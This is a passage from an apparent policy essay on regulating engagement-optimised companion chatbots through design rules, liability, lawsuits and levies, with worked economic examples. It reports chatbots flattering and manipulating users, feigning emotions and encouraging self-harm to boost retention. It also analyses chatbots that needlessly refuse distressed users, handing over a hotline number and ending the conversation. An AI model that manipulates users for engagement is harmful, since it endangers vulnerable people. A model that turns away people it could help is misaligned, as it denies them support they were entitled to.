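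Rules that name specific tactics also encourage companies to find new ones, especially if they select replies automatically. Chai's system learned what kept people chatting without anyone describing a tactic. Some lawmakers have therefore tried broader language. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, cites a Washington State law of March 2026 that prohibits manipulative engagement features. A bill in Virginia would have created a duty of loyalty, barring companies from putting retention metrics ahead of users' wellbeing.

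Virginia's approach comes closest to addressing the mechanism that critics of engagement optimization describe. It would apply when a company chooses between versions by counting return visits, even if no single reply looks manipulative. It would also be much harder to enforce, because a regulator would need the company's test results and some evidence that the chosen version was worse for users. The public has neither for the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

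### Approval and recall

Bernstein would treat companion chatbots more like medicines. Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot has adequate guardrails, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. After launch, it would have to report adverse effects and changes in how people use the product, such as how many hours they spend on it. A regulator could order a recall if the chatbot proved unsafe.

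She argues that competition keeps companies from acting alone, because a company that makes its chatbot less absorbing loses users to companies that don't. A common standard would bind them all. ChatGPT's slower growth after the release of the safer GPT-5 supports this argument. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear rise in sycophancy over time, so competition doesn't seem to be making every chatbot steadily worse.

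Approval before launch would be difficult. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) puts the time from development to market at about nine years for drugs and seven for medical devices, but chatbots change every few weeks. Companies could hardly fix their own mistakes if every update needed approval. If only new products needed it, the flattering version of GPT-4o would have escaped review, because it was an update to a model people were already using.

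Approval would also be harder for small companies to get. OpenAI could recruit the thousands of people needed for a wellbeing trial in an afternoon, but the average companion app probably earns too little to pay for one. Some of the apps that couldn't afford a trial may be dangerous, but others may be harmless or helpful.

Recall suits software better. Bernstein compares it to the remote updates carmakers now use to repair defects without owners having to do anything. She notes that most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, because companies know a regulator could force them to act. OpenAI in effect recalled its April 2025 update when it withdrew it, but it also chose which version to restore, and a regulator could have asked for one that flattered users less.

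Many Replika users grieved when the company changed their companions, a reaction people rarely have to a car recall. Bernstein acknowledges this distress and takes it as a reason to act before more people become attached. Acting early helps future users but not those who are already attached. A recall order for a companion should therefore come with advance notice and, where safe, a gradual change.

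Bernstein also argues that proposed bans on companion chatbots for minors are really recalls, because companies could bring them back after making them safe. The comparison is strained, because a recall normally follows a finding that a particular product is defective. The GUARD Act would exclude minors from a whole class of products without such a finding, and a company couldn't offer its companion to minors again by proving that it was good for teenagers.

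The duty to report may be the most valuable part of her proposal. Companies already collect data on how people use their products, so the added cost would be modest. If companies reported hours, retention and signs of crisis for each version, regulators could study the effects of optimization, which outsiders can't do now. The duty would also be less likely to do harm if the theory behind it were wrong.

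In the United States, design rules may also conflict with free speech rights. Bernstein argues that these rules govern how a product works, not what it expresses, and that courts have so far declined to treat companion chatbots' output as protected speech. Her argument is more convincing for rules on time limits and notifications than for rules on flattery, which a court can identify only by reading what the chatbot wrote.

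### Age checks, adult choice and exemptions

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) warns against copying social media rules. She opposes age checks for all users, warning labels, time limits and bans for minors, and she advises lawmakers not to scapegoat sycophancy. In her view, such rules rely on vague definitions of harm and cut children off from useful tools. She recommends parental controls, digital literacy and more research instead.

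Age checks burden all users, including adults. Under Article 48, a company may offer the restricted features only after it has used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult. An adult who wants a chatbot to remember last month's conversation about their illness will have to go through a check first. The company can't take the user's word for it, but it must offer at least one method that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. After the check, it must delete the information unless another law requires the company to keep it.

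Ambrose proposes a cheaper system in which parents mark a device as a child's, and apps and websites read that signal. Adults wouldn't have to prove their age, and companies wouldn't need to collect more personal data. But the system would miss children whose parents never turn it on, who may well be the least supervised. The signal would be a reasonable minimum for general assistants, but the case for stricter checks is stronger for apps that sell romance or sexual roleplay.

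Adults have a good claim to make their own choices about warmth and flattery. Some of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study deliberately sought affirmation, and a ban would deprive them of it. Defaults suit adults better than a ban. A company could ship its chatbot with less flattery, no pleading when users say goodbye and an optional daily limit, and let users change each setting. People who never thought about the settings would get the safer version.

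However, the argument from choice doesn't cover harm to others. A user who consents to flattery can't consent for the partner who is waiting for an apology. If flattery makes people less willing to repair their relationships, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest, that would justify a somewhat less flattering default than users would pick.

The rules will achieve little if they exempt the most popular products. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies are pushing for wording that would exclude some of their key products. Of New York's two laws, Article 47 exempts tools marketed for efficiency and so may miss most of the people who confide in a chatbot. Article 48 covers them, but it also applies rules written for artificial friends to a teenager's homework assistant. A definition based on what the chatbot is doing at the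 time would avoid both problems. The rules on emotional appeals and memory would then apply when a conversation turned personal, but not when it was about algebra.

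## Liability for harm

Design rules work only if lawmakers know in advance which features cause harm. Liability leaves that judgment to the company, which knows its chatbot best, but makes the company pay damages to people the chatbot harms. A company that expects to pay will count the harm among its costs before it releases the chatbot.

Suppose a hypothetical company could spend $40 million testing its updates with vulnerable users, which would cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 20% to 8%. The expected harm (its size times its probability) would fall from $100 million to $40 million, so the testing would prevent more harm than it costs. A company that had to pay for the full harm would save $20 million on average by testing, while one that never paid damages would have no financial reason to test.

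The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. That usually means placing the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. The company is almost certainly in that position for hidden flattery, because it sets the reward weights and sees the test results. But the user may be in that position when the harm is a late night that they could easily have ended by closing the app.

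### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

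Either rule would persuade the company in the example to do the testing. But $40 million of expected harm would remain, and only strict liability would make the company pay for it. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that under negligence, people who take reasonable care pay nothing for the remaining harm, so they have no reason to do less of the risky activity. For example, a court considers whether a driver drove carefully but not whether the trip was worth taking.

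In the earlier advertising example, the chatbot company made 20 cents on each hour of chatting and added retention effort until the user chatted for 20 hours a month. Suppose that each hour also does 10 cents of expected harm, even with reasonable precautions. Under negligence, a careful company ignores that harm and still aims for 20 hours. Under strict liability, its profit per hour falls from 20 cents to 10, and it stops at 15 hours.

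Strict liability therefore limits use as well as carelessness. But people who expect compensation have less reason to protect themselves, so courts often reduce damages for careless victims. Shavell also showed that no liability rule gives both injurers and victims the right incentives for how much to engage in an activity.

### When a company can't pay

A company is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. If the company in the example has only $300 million, it can lose no more than that over a $500 million harm. Under strict liability, the testing then saves it 12% of $300 million, or $36 million. The testing costs $40 million, so the company skips it.

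Negligence works better in this case because a careful company owes no damages. Without the testing, the company would expect to pay 20% of $300 million, or $60 million, in damages, while the testing would cost it only $40 million. This assumes that courts can tell which precautions were reasonable, which is hard with a technology this new.

| Company's assets | Damages avoided under strict liability | Damages avoided under negligence | Does the company spend the $40 million? |
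|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $60 million | $100 million | Yes, under both rules |
| $300 million | $36 million | $60 million | Only under negligence |
| $52 million | $6 million | $10 million | No, under neither rule |

The last row covers two bids for Character.AI's assets in December 2026. The company had filed for bankruptcy on October 12, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for its platform, with an offer of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney offered $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property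 and for certain legal claims it holds. Both sales need court approval, and the company expected a hearing on December 7 and 8.

Character.AI asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows, so the buyers would not inherit its lawsuits. *Disney Wants Character.AI’s Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) relays a Wired report that Disney asked the company to file for bankruptcy for this purpose. Such a sale doesn't necessarily hurt people with claims, because buyers may pay more for assets without lawsuits attached and the proceeds go to creditors. But there may be little to share, since the company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Even with no other creditors, a family that won $500 million could collect only about a tenth of it from the two bids.

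Money can also leave a company before the claims arrive. According to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026), Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology, roughly 50 times the two bids combined. By the time of the bankruptcy, the company estimated its assets at $50 million to $100 million.

It is unclear how much lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy. Law360 reports that the company blamed high development costs, while CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) gives legal trouble as part of the explanation. Liability may also have changed the company's behavior. In November 2025, after several families had sued, it stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters, although lawmakers were also pressing it.

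### Insurance and parent companies

Insurance can restore the incentive that a judgment-proof company lacks. An insurer covering the whole $500 million would need to charge about $100 million without the testing and $40 million with it. The company would then do the testing, because spending $40 million on it would save $60 million in premiums.

However, a company with $300 million wouldn't buy that policy voluntarily. Testing and insurance together would cost it $80 million, while going without both would cost an expected $60 million. Governments would have to make the insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. Insurers would also need to check what precautions a company takes and estimate the risk of harm. Estimating the risk would be especially difficult, since nobody knows how often chatbots cause a crisis.

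Another solution is to make a richer company pay. Shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested, so a large company could put a risky chatbot in a subsidiary with few assets. A law could hold the parent company responsible for harm if the parent controlled the subsidiary's design decisions. But large companies might then stop funding careful startups along with careless ones.

OpenAI has far more to lose in a lawsuit than a small developer. With annualized revenue of about $50 billion, it could pay a $500 million judgment, so it has a reason to avoid one. The average companion app brings in about $360,000 a year, so its owner could hardly pay for one serious injury. Liability alone will therefore do least to deter the developers of small companion apps, who may have the strongest reasons to encourage attachment.

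### Lawsuits over chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the app's design had drawn him into a harmful emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including claims about defective design. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier, although Google was not Character.AI's parent company. The ruling decided only that her allegations, if true, could support these claims.

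In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and others from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the settled suits accused the platform of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. No jury decided whether the app's design caused Sewell's death. The companies did not disclose the settlement terms, so competitors can't tell how much such harm is likely to cost.

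Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that features such as memory and constant validation made him dependent on it. They later alleged that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards on suicide to increase engagement. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death and says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict.

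State governments followed in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October suits are separate but share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to raise engagement and build dependence.

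The eight states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI responds in Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) that it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them.

Texas filed its own suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman on October 23. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the state's claim that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human emotions to earn users' trust and "further engagement". Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas also alleges the chatbot is addictive to children. The state seeks $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026).

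The state also wants OpenAI to block minors from ChatGPT and to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, points out that the attorney general, Ken Paxton, is running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, who owns a competing chatbot. That is a reason to wait for the evidence, though it doesn't make the allegations false.

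### Meta's settlement and addictive design

The states' case against Meta is the closest model for the suits against OpenAI. In 2023, a group of states accused Meta of designing its platforms to "entice, engage and ultimately ensnare" young users, according to CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026). Meta settled on August 26, 2026, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland.

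*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general $12 billion, plus about $5 billion if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains that some reports give a total of $18 billion because they include a separate deal with Texas.

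Meta also agreed to change its platforms for teenagers. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, lists a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can change, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and no push notifications during school hours. An independent auditor will check compliance, but Bansal and Hendrix cite a concern that the public is unlikely to see the data. They also quote a Stanford researcher who notes that the settlement does not restrict infinite scroll.

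The settlement sets no legal precedent, since Meta denied the allegations and the court never decided whether its features broke the law. But it suggests that the threat of a large judgment can make a company accept limits on use. The payment doesn't rise with teenagers' future use, so it won't make Meta account for the harm from each extra hour, and reducing that harm will depend on the new limits.

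The payment that depends on competitors addresses Bernstein's worry that a company acting alone will lose users, but it also gives state officials a financial reason to impose Meta's terms on those competitors. Keller (2026) says in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that she has found no precedent for such an arrangement. Under a later settlement with Alabama, TikTok pays the state $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with the company.

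New Mexico, which stayed out of the multistate settlement, won a separate case against Meta. In September 2026, a jury found that Meta had deceived Facebook users about how it handled their data, and on October 21 a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion. Meta plans to appeal (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The verdict is a court finding, but it concerns misleading statements, not addictive features.

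| Case | Main allegation | Outcome | Did a court find that engagement features caused harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and related suits against Character.AI | Chatbots harmed teenagers, including by encouraging suicide | Settled in January 2026, terms undisclosed | No |
| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged a teenager's suicide | OpenAI denies responsibility | No |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | False claims of safety, manipulation of users | Filed on October 14, 2026 | No |
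| Texas v. OpenAI and Altman | Deception, failure to protect children | Filed on October 23, 2026 | No |
| States v. Meta | Addictive design, misleading the public | Settled on August 26, 2026, for up to $17.1 billion | No |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Deception about privacy | $25 billion judgment on October 21, 2026 | No, the case concerned other conduct |

### Design defects and unfair practices

Private plaintiffs often argue that engagement features are design defects. A design can be defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Many American courts also want evidence of a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. For a chatbot, that design might be a less flattering version that the company tested and rejected.

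Internal records could therefore decide these cases. OpenAI had other versions of GPT-4o to choose from when it released HH, the flattering one. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites leaked documents in which Meta said it was training chatbots to message users first in order to improve retention. Such documents would help a plaintiff prove why a company chose a feature, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the feature was dangerous.

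Liability for defective products is much closer to negligence when courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, even though lawyers often call it strict. A company whose design passes the test pays nothing for the harm that remains. Even if the plaintiffs win, these cases may lead to safer chatbots without giving companies a reason to reduce how much people use them.

States rely more on consumer protection laws, which prohibit deceptive and unfair practices. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. This test fits the economics of internalities fairly well, since users can't easily avoid a harm they don't foresee.

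Deception is usually easier to prove, because the state can compare what a company said with what it knew. But a company could respond by making fewer claims about safety without changing its chatbot. Inserra (2026) raises a similar objection to the Meta judgment in *Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico’s $25 Billion Meta Penalty*, arguing that the safest response for platforms is to make fewer promises and remove more content.

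### Proving what caused the harm

In most civil cases, plaintiffs have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their injury, and a saved conversation alone isn't enough to prove that.

This rule can make a company pay far too little or somewhat too much. Suppose 7 in every 10,000 users would have a mental health crisis anyway, and a flattering version of the chatbot raises the number to 10, which means it caused 3 of them. If nothing distinguishes the cases, the chance that the chatbot caused any given one is only 30%, so all 10 users lose in court and the company pays nothing. If the number instead rises to 15, the chance is 53%, and all 15 users win, including the 7 who would have had a crisis anyway.

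A court could avoid this by awarding each person damages in proportion to the chance that the chatbot was responsible. In the first case, ten people would each receive 30% of their losses, and the company would pay for exactly three crises. But courts rarely do this, and they would need the comparison between chatbot versions that no one has published. Lawsuits may bring that comparison to light, since a judge can order a company to hand over its A/B test results.

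### Small harms and missing plaintiffs

Few people will sue over a lost hour of sleep or a friend who never apologized. If a flattering chatbot does $20 of harm to each of 10 million people, the total is $200 million, but no one will hire a lawyer to recover $20. A class action can combine their claims, though a judge may refuse it if users' circumstances differ too much. Someone whose friend never apologized probably has no legal claim.

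In principle, courts could make up for victims who never sue by awarding higher damages to those who do. If only one victim in ten recovers anything, awarding that person ten times their loss would make the company pay for the full harm. But the right multiple for chatbots is unknown because nobody knows how many people they harm.

A state can seek penalties without individual users having to sue. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the New Mexico jury counted 43,899,720 violations, each with a maximum penalty of $5,000. That comes to about $219 billion, which the judge reduced to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Penalties counted this way can make millions of small wrongs too expensive for a company to ignore. But neither total measures the harm to users, so a penalty could easily be much too large or too small.

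### Free speech and platform immunity

Character.AI argued in Garcia's case that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. The judge said she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that early stage, and the parties settled before the question was resolved. OpenAI is likely to raise the same defense in the cases against it.

Settlements raise a separate free speech issue. *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal* (Kosseff, 2026) argues that states used the threat of liability to obtain speech restrictions they couldn't impose directly. *No, the Meta Settlement Isn't a First Amendment Problem* (Weiland, 2026) replies that technology companies have used the First Amendment to strike down ordinary consumer protection laws, and that the settlement's critics extend this trend. As with design rules, the free speech concern deserves more weight if a settlement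 controls what a chatbot may say than if it only limits hours of use.

Companies may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model generates the replies. Character.AI might have had a better argument for characters that users wrote, but its model still generated those characters' replies.

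### Refusing to help distressed users

A company may have to pay if its chatbot contributes to a death, but it receives nothing for preventing one. Suppose that, among 100,000 distressed users, a chatbot that keeps talking causes one crisis and prevents three. A more cautious chatbot gives everyone a hotline number and ends the conversation, which causes no crises and prevents none. The cautious version leaves two more people in crisis, but it is cheaper for a company that has to pay for the crises its chatbot causes.

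Courts could reduce this problem by treating needless refusals as negligent too. But someone a chatbot turned away would find it hard to prove that a conversation would have helped. Lawmakers could instead protect companies from liability if they follow a tested procedure for responding to distress, as long as the tests count unhelpful refusals as failures.

Blocking all minors from ChatGPT, as Texas requests, would have the same drawback on a larger scale. It would prevent bad responses to teenagers in a crisis, but also appropriate ones, which general assistants gave far more often in the test that JCOTS cited.

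### A duty of care and the AI LEAD Act

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to give chatbot companies a duty of care toward minors. The companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm, test their chatbots for child safety and publish the results. The group notes that no federal law specifically requires such testing and that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments.

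The proposal is a form of negligence liability with clearer obligations. Published tests would help families show what a company knew and help careful companies show they had acted reasonably. But a company that met the standard would still have no reason to take the remaining harm into account, and the duty would not protect adults.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would cover adults as well. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, settling a question that plaintiffs now have to argue state by state because some courts hesitate to call software a product. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings. California's SB 243 already lets people sue over violations of its own rules, but the federal bill would let them sue over dangerous designs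 that no specific rule prohibits.

Under the bill, plaintiffs would still have to prove that a design caused an injury, and the bill would do little for people whose losses are too small to sue over. A family that won its case could still find that the company had no money left to pay them. Compulsory insurance would help with that, but it would make it harder for small companies to enter the market.

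## Levies on engagement

A levy charges a company as people use its chatbot, so nobody has to win a lawsuit first. It can therefore cover small harms to millions of people, which courts handle badly, and the government collects the money before the company can go bankrupt. But the government has to decide what to tax and at what rate, usually without knowing which users were harmed.

### The attention tax

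Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, propose a Pigouvian levy on companies that capture people's attention and sell it to advertisers. They wrote mainly about social media. In their model, platforms supply attention, advertisers buy it, and each further hour costs more to capture than the last. The tax on an hour is

*T* = SMC(*Q*\*) − PMC(*Q*\*)

The social marginal cost (SMC) is the cost of one more hour of attention to everyone, including the platform. The private marginal cost (PMC) is the part of that cost the platform bears. *Q*\* is the efficient amount of attention, where the value of one more hour equals its SMC.

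The right tax depends on the harm from another hour at the efficient amount of use, which may be well below the harm from another hour today. Suppose another hour now does 40 cents of harm because people are already tired and short of sleep, but would do only 15 cents of harm if they used the product the efficient amount. The tax should be 15 cents an hour. A government that measured today's harm and charged 40 cents would reduce use too much.

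Belgroun and colleagues count damage to users' own health as an externality. This makes sense in their model because users are not a party to the sale between the platform and the advertiser. The reasoning is weaker for chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose subscribers are the customers. Harm to subscribers justifies a levy only if they misjudge the harm or can't act on their own judgment.

The paper also describes a variant by Carnovale and Ramirez (2022), in *Online Platforms & Mental Health*, who wrote about social media, video games and online pornography. They would charge a platform only for the time each user spends above a threshold:

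*T* = *t*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *t*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *t*(*x*<sub>N</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the time that user *i* spends on the platform, and *N* is the number of users. The charge *t*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is zero below the threshold *x̄*. Above the threshold, the charge is *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*), which rises with the excess time.

Because mental harm is hard to value in dollars, Carnovale and Ramirez tie the tax to the revenue a platform earns from time past a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 hours a month, the platform earns 30 cents an hour, and the tax takes all the revenue from additional hours. The platform would owe $3 for a user who spends 70 hours and nothing for one who spends 50. It would then have no reason to keep anyone on past 60 hours, and it might stop sending notifications to people who are close to that point.

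### A levy that users don't have to pay

Most taxes on harmful products work by raising the price that buyers pay. A levy on chatbots could work even if users still paid nothing, because it would make keeping them less profitable. In the earlier model of an advertising-funded chatbot, a levy of *t* dollars an hour changes the company's condition for adding retention effort to

(*r* − *c* − *t*)*h*′(*e*) = *k*′(*e*)

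In the earlier example, where the company made 20 cents on each hour, a levy of 10 cents an hour has the same effect as 10 cents of strict liability. The user chats for 15 hours a month instead of 20. At a levy of 20 cents, the company no longer profits from extra hours and stops encouraging them, so the user chats for 10 hours, the amount they would choose without encouragement. At a higher levy, the company would lose money on every free hour, so it would limit free use or charge for it.

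The levy also affects subscriptions. In the earlier example, raising the chance of renewal by one percentage point paid for nearly two more hours of chatting. With a 10-cent levy, the company's margin falls from $18 to $16 and each hour costs it 20 cents, so the same increase pays for less than one extra hour.

The drawback of a levy on engagement is that it doesn't depend on why people stay. A company that keeps someone for an extra hour with better answers pays as much as one that does it with flattery, so the levy weakens the incentive to improve a chatbot as well as the incentive to make it clingy.

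### Choosing what to tax

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, propose tests for a corrective tax. The government must be able to verify the taxed quantity from records, and the company must be able to reduce it. The quantity should be the harmful activity itself or something close to it. A tax near the consumer suits harms that grow with use, while a tax on the developer suits harms from building a model.

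Faivre and Cen also think some harms are unsuitable for taxation. A tax on privacy violations or discrimination would imply that a company may commit as many as it can afford. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that encourages suicide or violence, which safety rules and damages should address instead. Overuse is better suited to a tax, since an hour of chatting is usually harmless and often valuable. Faivre and Cen don't discuss overuse, though their list of AI harms ranges from data centers' water use to catastrophic risk.

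| Tax base | What it discourages | How a company could avoid it | Useful activity it would hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Long sessions | Count as little time as possible, encourage short and frequent visits | Language practice, long study sessions |
| Messages | Back-and-forth conversation | Write fewer, longer replies | Tutoring, step-by-step help |
| Tokens | Long replies and heavy computing | Write shorter replies, change how the model divides up text | Programming and research by AI agents |
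| Advertising revenue | Selling users' attention | Switch to subscriptions or in-app purchases | Free access for people who can't pay |
| Notifications | Interruptions | Send emails, or hint in the chat that the user should return tomorrow | Medication reminders, alerts that a task is finished |
| Measured harm | Harmful replies | Turn away distressed users, or look less hard for signs of harm | Support for people who are already ill |

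Hours of use come closest to what critics worry about, but they are hard to count because someone may leave a chat open all afternoon and type for ten minutes. A tax on hours would also largely miss people who depend on chatbots but use them in many short visits.

Tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are a poor measure of engagement, though they are easy to count because companies already bill developers for them. Suppose an hour with a companion chatbot uses 10,000 tokens and an hour of unattended work by a programming agent uses 5 million. A tax that came to 10 cents for the chatbot would come to $50 for the agent, even though nobody is talking to the agent. Faivre and Cen note that a token tax would also miss the training of new models and might lead companies to develop AI in-house. Missing training matters little here, since overuse happens only when people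 chat.

Belgroun and colleagues suggest adding a charge for each notification above a threshold. Companies decide how many notifications to send, so the charge targets their behavior rather than how much users want to talk. It would apply to chatbots that message users first, as Meta reportedly trained its chatbots to do. But it would miss much of what keeps people chatting, which happens inside the conversation and involves no notifications.

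Taxing harm directly would be best if anyone could measure it. Build Up's *Societal Divides as a Taxable Negative Externality of Digital Platforms* proposes testing ways to measure a platform's "polarization footprint" and then perhaps taxing it. The equivalent for chatbots might be a count of users who show signs of a crisis. A tax on the raw count would penalize a company for serving people who were already ill. The government would need to tax the difference in that count between one version of a chatbot and another. Measuring that difference requires a randomized comparison, and no company has published one.

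Another option is to tax the methods that keep people engaged. *Platform-Driven Hate Speech* (Solferino, 2026) models a tax on how strongly a social media algorithm amplifies hateful posts, and Tech Policy Press' *To curb online harm to children, tax amplification* argues that existing safety rules leave amplification just as profitable, up to the legal limit. Chatbots have no feed, so the nearest equivalent would be a tax on retention effort, for example on the weight that user approval gets in training. This would avoid taxing the time people choose to spend with a chatbot, but a tax office would have to audit reward signals, and a company could achieve the same retention by choosing between versions in A/B tests.

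### Taxing advertising

The most concrete proposals from economists are for taxes on advertising revenue. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), Acemoglu and Johnson call for a flat 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. They would tax revenue rather than profits because international companies can move profits to low-tax countries. Subscriptions would be exempt. The tax is meant mainly to push companies away from a business that depends on holding people's attention, and secondarily to raise money.

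The economist Paul Romer had earlier proposed a tax that starts at $5 billion of revenue and rises in steps, with top rates of around 60% for Facebook and Google. He wanted to encourage the largest companies to break up. Acemoglu and Johnson set their threshold much lower because they think several smaller companies with the same business model would do the same damage.

In the retention model, a 50% tax halves *r* from 30 cents an hour to 15. After paying for computing, the company keeps 5 cents an hour instead of 20, and the user chats for 12.5 hours a month instead of 20. The tax would also reduce Meta's gain from personal conversations that help it target advertisements elsewhere. A levy on hours of chatting would not measure that gain.

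The tax would have little effect on most other chatbot companies. OpenAI would owe at most $1.25 billion on advertising revenue of $3 billion a year, or about 2.5% of its total revenue. It would actually owe less, because the tax would at first cover only American revenue. The entire companion app market is smaller than the exemption.

The tax would also push companies toward subscriptions, which Acemoglu and Johnson expect to reward quality. That may be right for news and video, but a chatbot company that moves from advertising to subscriptions has less reason to lengthen conversations and more reason to encourage attachment. Replika sold subscriptions to people who felt they needed their companions, and OpenAI set its target for daily users before ChatGPT carried any advertisements.

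### One rate for very different users

A levy has the same rate for everyone, although an hour of chatting may harm one person and help another pass an exam. Overuse was similarly uneven across people in the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users and computing is free. Ninety of them chat for 10 hours a month, which causes no harm. The other ten chat for 40 hours a month, and each of those hours causes $20 of harm. The company passes any tax on as an hourly price, and each extra dollar in that price makes every user chat for one hour less per month.

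Without a tax, a harmful user values the 20th hour at $20 and the 40th at nothing. Every hour after the 20th is worth less to the user than the $20 of harm it does. The net loss per hour rises from zero at the 20th hour to $20 at the 40th, so the total loss is ½ × 20 × $20 = $200 per harmful user, or $2,000 for all harmful users.

Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out the best single tax for such cases. Let *d*<sub>i</sub> be the harm from an hour of user *i*'s chatting, and *w*<sub>i</sub> the number of hours that user gives up when the price rises by a dollar. If the government raises the tax slightly above its current level *t*, users give up hours that were worth just *t* to them, because they have already dropped anything worth less. Each hour that user *i* gives up therefore brings a net gain of *d*<sub>i</sub> − *t*. The tax is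 right when these gains and losses cancel out:

*w*<sub>1</sub>(*d*<sub>1</sub> − *t*) + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>(*d*<sub>n</sub> − *t*) = 0

Solving for *t* gives an average of the harms, weighted by how strongly each user responds to the price:

*t* = (*w*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*d*<sub>n</sub>) / (*w*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>)

In the example, all the weights are 1, so the best tax is (90 × $0 + 10 × $20)/100 = $2 an hour. This tax makes each harmless user give up two hours they would have enjoyed, a loss of ½ × 2 × 2 = $2 per user, or $180 in total. Each harmful user now chats for 38 hours, which still leaves a loss of ½ × 18 × 18 = $162 per user, or $1,620 in total. The combined loss is $1,800, so the best uniform tax removes only 10% of the original $2,000 loss.

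The 10% figure matches the share of users who do harm. When everyone responds equally to the tax and all the harmful users do the same harm, the best uniform tax removes that same share of the loss. If one user in 100 did harm, it would remove 1%.

The result is worse if harmful users respond less to the price, as people with a strong habit might. The best tax falls to about $1.05 if they respond half as much as everyone else, and rises to about $3.64 if they respond twice as much.

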